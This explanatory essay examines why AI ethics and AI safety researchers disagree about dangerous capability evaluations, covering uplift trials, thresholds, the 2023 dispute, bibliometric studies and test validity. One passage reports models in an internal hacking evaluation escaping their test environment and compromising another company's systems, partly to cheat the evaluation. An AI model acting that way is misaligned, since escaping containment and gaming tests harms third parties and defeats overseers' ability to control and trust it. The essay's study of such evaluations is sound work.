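# Why AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about dangerous capability evaluations

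## What dangerous capability evaluations are and who argues about them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release and use the results to help decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Government institutes and independent groups also run some of these tests.

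Researchers who worry about AI disagree about the value of dangerous capability evaluations. The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who want to prevent severe harm from increasingly capable AI, whether through misuse or loss of control. Many of them treat the tests as a basis for decisions about releasing models. Many in the AI ethics community, which focuses on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI already in use, argue that the tests measure the wrong thing, serve as advertising for the companies that run them, and draw attention away from harms already happening.

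The usual account of dangerous capability evaluations comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups. The paper distinguishes what a model is able to do, which dangerous capability evaluations test, from what it is inclined to do, which "alignment evaluations" test. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that an obedient model that helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned.

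Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing for in a model, including hacking, deception, helping people acquire weapons, and copying itself onto other machines. They set the threshold for "extreme" harm at roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They excluded structural risk, meaning harm that depends heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about it. They also excluded harm from models that do important jobs badly, which they thought existing tests could catch. Much of what AI ethics researchers study falls under one of these exclusions, so the scope of the tests explains part of the later disagreement.

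### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company called Larch has finished a new language model and wants to know whether the model would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Larch and all its numbers are invented.

Larch's staff begin with a threat model, which states who would cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. In theirs, two people with undergraduate biology degrees, a rented room and $20,000 want to grow a known virus. They can buy equipment and find general methods, but they fail because laboratory work goes wrong in ways the methods don't explain, and they have no experienced colleague to ask. The AI model might give the advice that such a colleague would. Real threat models can be similar. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, offers sample wording about novices with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom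 laboratory technique is a major barrier.

Assumptions about the attacker matter because a model that greatly helps a novice may not help a state laboratory at all. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave these assumptions implicit or state them inconsistently. He wants testers to specify six attributes of the attacker in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

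Larch next chooses the tasks. It cannot ask volunteers to grow a dangerous virus, so as a stand-in its biologists write 100 questions, each describing a failed experiment on a harmless virus and asking what went wrong. The test relies on the assumption that people who answer such questions well could also rescue a real experiment.

Then Larch's engineers turn to elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it search tools, and try many ways of phrasing the questions. The model answers 55 of the 100 questions correctly on the first day and 74 two weeks later. Its underlying ability has not changed, which is why a test with little elicitation can give a falsely reassuring result. In a passage of its safety framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to using the highest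 capability settings, a version with almost no refusals, and the best available "scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages. Even so, OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by contrast, used low elicitation and warned that its results might understate the risk.

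A score of 74 still means little without a comparison. Larch recruits 90 biology graduates, randomly splits them into three groups, and gives them all the same questions. Graduates with only an internet search average 40. Those with an older AI model that anyone can download average 52, and those with Larch's new model average 58. This last group does worse than the new model alone because its members sometimes overrule the model when it is right. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. Against internet search, the new model's uplift is 18 points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison, defining harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. But if the older model counts among the tools people already have, the uplift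 is six points. The smaller figure is more relevant to marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools already make possible.

The choice of baseline can therefore determine the result. Some developers now compare a new model with a rival's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested whether its model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. Because the study had few participants and one large outlier, the report concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. Comparing models is the right way to judge what a single release adds, but it can miss a gradual increase in risk. If ten releases each added six points, each would look minor even though the total had risen by sixty.

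Before any testing, Larch had published a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Larch said it would act if graduates using the model did as well as working virologists do unaided. The virologists average 55. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) explains that such rules are appealing because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses.

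At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds of this general kind, but the thresholds they wrote differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' wording on cyber attacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm is expected from it, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

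Finally, the company decides how to release the model. Larch's graduates scored 58, above the line of 55, so the company releases the model only through its own servers, with a filter on virology questions. It does not publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone could then copy the model and remove the filter. Another company might have cited the six-point gap and released the model freely.

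Real decisions are less mechanical. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly, because of cybersecurity concerns, as an example of what can happen when a model crosses a high threshold. If Anterola and colleagues are right that Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold by then, the company probably relied more on its judgement of the model than on a threshold set beforehand. Results can also be inconclusive. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, yet the model is publicly available. He also cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Montreal institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it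 is safe.

### The main kinds of test, and who runs them

Larch combined a question set with a human uplift trial. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, and they let testers compare models directly. Over time, though, models score so high that a set no longer distinguishes between them, which testers call saturation.

In agent tasks, testers give a model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets. *ANCHOR* (2026) traces this work to studies from 2024, including one by Kinniment and colleagues on whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves without help. Such tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, partly to obtain information that would help them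 cheat.

Human uplift trials measure people. Testers assign participants to work with or without the model and compare how they do, which is the most direct way to find out whether AI helps and also one of the most expensive. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model as an attacker would, changing course as they learn what works. Red-teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists. It does not by itself show whether a whole population of non-experts would do better with the model than without it, as Amazon researchers argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

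Developers do much of this testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues considered internal testing irreplaceable because a company's own staff know the model's design and have the deepest access to it, but they also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compiled a list of public biology evaluations from 2023 and 2024, and developers account for nine of its 18 entries. Of the six entries that involve a controlled study with human participants, five come from developers and one from RAND, an American research organisation. Other testers include academic teams, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and the British and American government AI safety institutes, which jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The list is not exhaustive and is now two years old, so it gives only a rough idea of the balance. Still,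 it helps explain why critics ask so much about the companies' motives, because the evidence that bears most directly on human uplift came mainly from firms with a product to sell.

### Two communities with different origins

AI ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of technology. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, write that it gained momentum when AI systems in real use began to cause visible, documented harms. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. A typical question is whether a hiring or policing system treats some groups worse than others and, if so,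 who is responsible. Researchers in the field often attribute harms to institutions as much as to software.

AI safety has different origins, and Roytburg and Miller begin its history with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into a technical research programme. The community also drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the AI safety community spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Safety researchers typically ask whether a model would deceive the people overseeing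 it or could help a terrorist. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), and the newest work often appears first in preprints and on blogs.

The two groups largely trained in different places, under different people. For this reason Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, rejected talk of a "schism" in a July 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted. The word implies that a single community split, but in her view the two groups were never one community.

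People don't always mean the same thing by "AI safety." *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that the term covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. That definition includes work on biased hiring software, but the paper finds that people in the field often use the term more narrowly.

The labels also fit many individuals badly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the picture of two opposed camps a caricature. They do accept that there is a real underlying difference, since safety researchers tend to think uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. But people who agree on that point can disagree about open-source models, corporate power or how fast AI is improving, and security professionals,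 regulators and the open-source community fit neither camp well. Many researchers also work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller found that the two sides rarely write papers together, but still classed 51% of authors with at least two relevant papers as mixed. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, active since about 2024, holds a conference that draws researchers from both communities.

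### The quarrel of 2023

The hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers predates the event that made it famous. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), a history of the dispute by the mathematician Olle Häggström, opens with that remark.

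The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and asked for shared safety protocols overseen by independent outside experts. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. The first work cited in its notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a landmark AI ethics critique of large language models.

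On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply rejecting the letter, which had cited their critique. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. The four endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to mark synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their view that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes a blunter comment from Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

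Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 people in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). This gave the critics a new reason for suspicion, because some of the people warning of catastrophe ran the companies building the technology. Shevlane and colleagues published their paper the same month, with co-authors from three such companies, so dangerous capability evaluations entered public debate during this argument.

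Both sides were dismissive. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethics researcher, calling extinction risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom he counts among the ethicists, calling it "just science fiction". On the safety side, he cites Yudkowsky sneering at "AI ethics" and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, saying that machines smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", and Häggström accuses two critics of AI safety, Gebru and Émile Torres, of cutting those words when they quoted Hinton.

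Häggström concludes that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety. His evidence is a reading of the literature and conversations with colleagues, which is weak support for a claim about two communities. Bristow and colleagues record grievances in both directions. Ethics researchers complain that safety advocates have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status, and that companies now embracing safety have punished people for raising those concerns. Safety researchers complain that their work has been likened to a religion or a fetish. Some people refused to choose a side. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, wrote in June 2023 that present harms and uncertain future ones both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers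 co-sign new statement*.

### Four disputes about the tests

Where dangerous capability evaluations are concerned, the argument divides into four disputes.

1. Researchers disagree about whether the tests have construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure, and ecological validity, the degree to which its result holds under real-world conditions.
2. They disagree about whether developers gain from publicising how dangerous their models are, and whether commercial interest distorts what the companies report.
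3. They disagree about attention displacement, the claim that concern about catastrophic AI risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms.
4. They disagree about how much weight anticipated harm, which researchers expect but nobody has yet recorded, should carry against present harm, which is already on record.

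## What studies of published research show about the divide

The angriest remarks of 2023 came from a few prominent people, who may not speak for the thousands of researchers in either field. Two pairs of researchers have studied the published record instead. One pair counted who writes papers with whom, and the other looked at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a wide separation, though some of it comes from how they measured it and very little of it is hostile.

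### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

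The keywords also determined how each paper was classified. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list (2,874 papers) and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (2,959). The other 609 were mixed. Authors were labeled according to their papers, and the main analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two people from the same community, a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, random pairing would put only about 51% of ties within a community. To test whether chance could explain the divide, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, which are randomised versions of it. One kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among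 authors. The other kept the labels and each author's number of ties but changed who was tied to whom. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network was far more segregated than the random ones.

Still, the 83% probably overstates the separation. Mixed authors make up 51% of the 4,564, and it is unclear how the calculation treated them. Roytburg and Miller give separate homophily figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These fit the overall figure exactly if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each, with no mixed category. Apparently the calculation either left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the 83% describes only the less mixed half of the network.

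The analysis is also partly circular, because the labels and the ties come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper creates a tie between them and also pushes both their labels towards safety. Some homophily would therefore appear even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field. Neither null model corrects for this, since both break the connection between authors' labels and the papers they wrote together. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

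Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of these chains, and concluded that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals. In their headline statement of this result, they report that about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the communities, but their detailed results give the figure for authors.

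But when they shuffled the labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. So almost all of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, rather than from the boundary between safety and ethics. In the fragility test, removing the 50 best-connected authors cut the share carried by the top 1% from 58.0% to 13.2%, but it fell about as steeply with the labels shuffled, from 52.9% to 14.1%. AI safety has a similar structure internally. *What holds AI safety together?*, in which a group of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers, shows that people with more than one affiliation make up under 10% of authors but over 60% of the quarter who do most to link others.

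The number of steps it takes to get from one researcher to another is a better sign of real separation. Chains of five steps or fewer link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, a real but modest gap. Chains of the same length link 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Part of the apparent divide between the two communities is therefore due to ethics researchers being scattered.

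The keywords also may not identify the same two communities that quarrelled in 2023. The ethics list includes "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright", and a third of the papers came from language-processing conferences. Someone who builds hate-speech detectors would count as an ethics researcher here, even if they had never thought about catastrophic risk. The safety list includes "explainability", which many ethics researchers also study. In a check on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords wrongly matched 41% of unrelated papers to safety and 56% to ethics. The language model then removed most of these errors, and its judgments matched those of human judges in more than 90% of 120 test cases, but it did not change how the remaining papers were divided between the two sides.

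### Whether papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether researchers read each other's work, because they learn from and argue with many people they never write with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network cannot capture this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer by examining the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how seriously a paper addresses the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it brings the other field's concerns into its own work. Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four modes.

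| Mode | How a paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither takes up its positions nor uses its concerns | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Radical confrontation | Takes up its positions in order to reject them | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes its concerns without engaging its positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | Engages its positions and works on a shared problem | 1.19% | 2.14% |

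Of the papers across both fields, 95.4% did not engage with the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright. The counts are small (26 ethics papers and six safety papers), but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Some of the ethics papers argued that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack.

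About 40% of safety papers mention AI ethics at least once, while 25% of ethics papers mention AI safety. Most of these mentions are superficial, and the papers containing them still count as disengaged (34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers). For example, a safety paper might list bias among the risks of AI in its first paragraph and never return to it.

Papers that bridge the two fields are mostly about values. A typical bridging paper takes a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, and discusses whose preferences it should use. None of the 59 bridging papers covered how to make models robust against attack, a subject that appeared in a fifth of the disengaged papers.

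Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if the explanation persuaded them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had seen the model's explanations before revising their scores.

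They checked every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it labelled disengaged. If just 2% of the disengaged labels were wrong, the model missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer effort to bring social science into safety research. That made the two fields easier to separate, but it probably removed some of the papers most likely to bridge them.

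A larger problem is that the 95.4% figure has no baseline for comparison. Most scientific papers don't discuss most neighbouring fields, and for good reason. Someone explaining how a neural network stores facts has no particular need to discuss hiring discrimination. Without the same measurement for another pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics, nobody can tell whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers ignore each other's work unusually often.

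### A shared complaint about benchmarks

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the ethics and safety literatures overlap in their criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Researchers in both fields warn about poorly specified tests, unsuitable metrics, results that others cannot reproduce, and test questions that leak into training data.

The overlap is clearest in the 163 papers from the three rare modes. Their most common theme was that claims about safety need better evidence, which came up in 53 of the 71 ethics papers and 70 of the 92 safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite concerns about construct validity from both sides. From the ethics side, they quote Eriksson and colleagues, who write that "many benchmarks do not have a clear definition of what they claim to measure". From the safety side, they cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who studied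 probes, tools that read a model's internal states. A probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not".

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Interviewees from technical, social science and governance backgrounds all said that computational tests have weak construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are meant to measure. One objected that "people have this obsession with a single metric". They agreed less about how to fix this. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than the others did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people already interested in both fields, so their sample probably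 overstates how much the wider communities agree.

Ethics papers mostly examine whether a test captures unfair outcomes, while safety papers examine whether it captures misuse, unreliability or uncontrollable abilities. Researchers in the two fields can therefore agree that a benchmark is badly built but disagree about what should replace it.

### Where the arguments part

Counting papers cannot show why people disagree. One team of researchers tried to find out by mapping the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers. Two language models separately broke each guest's case into premises and sorted these into facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. A third model reconciled their answers. The team then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for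 the premises on which each pair first disagreed.

On extinction risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and on whether anyone could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle narrow disagreements of this kind, so better tests could help.

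The method is good at finding the point where two opposed arguments diverge. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, though they did not check how the models later classified the disagreements. But the optimists and pessimists it compares are not the ethics and safety communities. Bias and discrimination account for only 50 of the 3,215 topic labels the models assigned to guests' conclusions.

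More importantly, the method excludes much of what those communities argue about. It counts two conclusions as a disagreement only if one person could not consistently hold both, and it ignores differences of emphasis. But a person can believe both that AI might one day cause a catastrophe and that present harms deserve more attention now. The method would therefore exclude most of the dispute over priorities before the analysis began, so the low share of value disagreements provides little evidence about that dispute.

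### Dismissal in print and in public

AI ethics and AI safety papers neglect each other's field but rarely dismiss it openly, and most of the open dismissal comes from a small minority of ethics papers. Even papers that engage with the other field seldom reject its work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model record the stance papers took each time they discussed a risk or a remedy, and it labelled only 1.4% of 1,254 cases as contesting the risk or remedy. Nobody checked those labels against independent human judgement, so the exact figure is uncertain.

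People can also think a concern is exaggerated without dismissing it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

The imbalance between the fields may partly reflect where their researchers publish polemics. FAccT and AIES accept critical essays, so an ethics researcher's attack on AI safety can enter the scholarly record. A safety researcher's attack on AI ethics is more likely to appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that neither study covered. Counting blog posts and social media might make the hostility look more common and more evenly split between the fields.

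These studies are limited in what they can show about dangerous capability evaluations because much of the work, and much of the criticism, appears in company reports, government publications and preprints. By one count, three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, and only 55 of them were mainly about these evaluations.

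## Whether the tests measure what they claim to measure

Researchers in both fields complain about flawed benchmarks. The problem is more serious for dangerous capability evaluations, because developers use a model's scores on questions or practice tasks to draw conclusions about the risk of a catastrophe. Critics argue that these conclusions need far more evidence than the scores provide. Psychologists also try to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They have argued about this kind of inference since the 1950s, and AI researchers now discuss it mostly in terms borrowed from psychology.

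### Where the criticism came from

AI ethics researchers were among the first to apply these ideas to AI. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues published *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They criticised two tests that many researchers treated as measures of general ability: ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, for understanding English. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark for general ability makes no more sense than such a museum. Particular people assemble a dataset for particular purposes, and a high score shows only that a system does well on the examples they chose. The paper recommended tests of specific, clearly stated tasks, along with methods such as audits and error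 analysis.

Raji and colleagues were attacking claims of progress, at a time when dangerous capability evaluations hardly existed. By their standard a set of virology questions is an improvement on GLUE, since virology is a far narrower subject than English. Their objection has more force when someone uses the virology score to support a claim about bioweapons, which depends on much more than virology.

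### Four ways a test can fall short

Larch, the invented company that wanted to know whether its model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, wrote 100 questions about failed experiments. Those questions could be poor evidence for several reasons.

Content validity is how well a test covers every important part of an ability. If 90 of Larch's questions are about keeping cells alive and none is about purifying a virus, a model could score 90 and still be useless at purification, which is a necessary step. Criterion validity is how closely scores agree with an outside result that people already trust. Larch's test would have criterion validity if people who score well on it also rescue more failed experiments in a real laboratory.

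Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test separates one ability from others. If models that get better at law exams improve just as much on Larch's questions, the questions may be measuring general exam-taking ability. Ecological validity, the degree to which a test reflects real conditions, is also doubtful. Larch's biologists describe each failed experiment clearly and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details are relevant.

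*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats all of these as aspects of construct validity, while *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) treats construct validity as one of several kinds of validity. The difference is mostly in the labels.

### Two theories of what makes a test valid

Researchers disagree more deeply about what testers have to show. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave one answer in 1955, which philosophers call the nomological (lawlike) account. On this account, a construct, meaning an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Testers first write down this network of relations, then check whether scores fit it.

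*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) illustrates this with the example of reasoning ability. A leading theory of human abilities links reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to neighbouring abilities, such as working memory. If scores on a reasoning test were unrelated to any of these, psychologists would doubt that the test measured reasoning. A network for virology troubleshooting might predict that practising virologists outscore chemists, and that models with high scores also do well on other tests of laboratory method. If the chemists did just as well, Larch would have to rethink its questions.

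The argument-based account, which Freiesleben calls "inferential", comes from Samuel Messick's 1989 work and Michael Kane's later refinements. In this account, validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, so the same score can be valid support for one claim and useless for another. The tester lists every inference between the score and the conclusion and gives evidence for each.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. The argument-based account does little to clarify what an ability is, and it stretches validity to include the ethical consequences of using a test, which makes it hard to say when anyone has established validity. Freiesleben also considers a causal account from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires the ability to exist in the test-taker and cause the score. That requirement is too demanding for language models, because researchers have mostly found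 internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours and not for anything as complex as reasoning.

The case for the nomological account is strongest for vague, contested words like "reasoning". In dangerous capability evaluations, testers can describe fairly precisely what it would mean for a model to help a novice grow a virus. They have more difficulty justifying the step from a test score to that conclusion, and from there to a decision about release, so the argument-based account suits these evaluations better. Freiesleben partly agrees, accepting that the nomological account would benefit from the argument-based tradition when people consider the legal and ethical implications of scores. Kane, in turn, thought that inferences about abstract abilities usually need a nomological network to support them.

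Messick's concern with consequences also resembles the AI ethics community's complaint that these tests direct attention to the wrong harms. That may be true, but a test can do this and still measure the ability it claims to measure. Whether measuring that ability was a good use of effort is a separate question that needs different evidence.

### From a virology score to the risk of an attack

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good case for the argument-based method because its best-known result is striking. Götting and colleagues, from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions, published it in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory work, much of which people learn by doing it, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and outscored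 94% of the experts when compared on the questions each had answered.

The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an AI-generated summary on an incident-monitoring site, goes from this result to the possible development of bioweapons in two sentences. Getting from the score to the claim that a model raises the risk of an attack takes at least eight inferences.

| Inference | How it could fail | Evidence it needs |
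|---|---|---|
| 1. The score reflects what the model knows | Questions leaked into training data, or the answer key contains errors | Unpublished questions, reworded versions, a second group of experts checking the answers |
| 2. The model would do as well on other virology problems | The questions cover some techniques heavily and miss others | A list of the necessary laboratory tasks, with questions drawn from every part of it |
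| 3. It would give a novice equally good advice | Novices leave out crucial details or misunderstand the answer | Records of novices using the model on real problems |
| 4. The novice could carry out the advice | The work needs trained hands | Controlled trials in laboratories |
| 5. The novice would do worse with other tools | A search engine or an older model gives the same help | A comparison group with the best existing tools |
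| 6. Lack of this help is what stops attackers | They fail at obtaining the pathogen, producing enough of it or releasing it | A threat model that specialists have checked against past attempts |
| 7. The released model would give the help | It refuses, or the company's filters block the answer | Determined attempts by outsiders to get past the safeguards |
| 8. Someone would use it for an attack | Few people with the intent ever try | Intelligence and criminal records |

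The test's designers did most of their work on the first two inferences. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which makes gross errors less likely. But coverage depends on how a developer runs the test. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of the 279 questions in the version it describes need images, and Beam's developers ran only the remaining 107. Someone troubleshooting an experiment often has to judge a dish of cells by its appearance, so the text-only score leaves out an important part of the job. The report warns readers not to treat this score as a result for the whole test. Beam's developers also used a second question set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Adding this set reduces the need to draw conclusions about dangerous viruses from questions about harmless ones,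 but it does not strengthen inferences three to eight.

The experts' low scores are also puzzling, because these virologists were answering questions in their own specialities and got almost four in five wrong. The questions may test rare know-how, the marking may be strict, or experts may disagree about some answers. Whatever the reason, virologists can evidently do their jobs without scoring highly, so the score alone doesn't show that a model with double their score would be twice as useful in a laboratory, or even as useful as one of them. But a virologist usually knows one speciality well, and a model that can advise on all of them might be more useful to a novice than any single expert.

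Controlled trials can provide evidence on inferences three to five. The sixth and eighth are harder to test, because no ethical experiment can show what stops real attackers or how many people would become attackers if they had better help. Testers have to rely on the few past cases and on the judgement of specialists, who may disagree.

A model may be dangerous even if one of the eight inferences is weak. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are true is then about 17%. That is far too low for a company to announce that its model raises the risk of an attack, but high enough to justify precautions against an event that could kill tens of thousands of people. Critics who say the score proves little and safety researchers who want to act on it can both be right.

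### Matching claims to evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to state the disagreement more precisely. They ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, or a construct, which a tester can only infer. They then compare the claim with the property the test measured. The more the two differ, the stronger the evidence has to be. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

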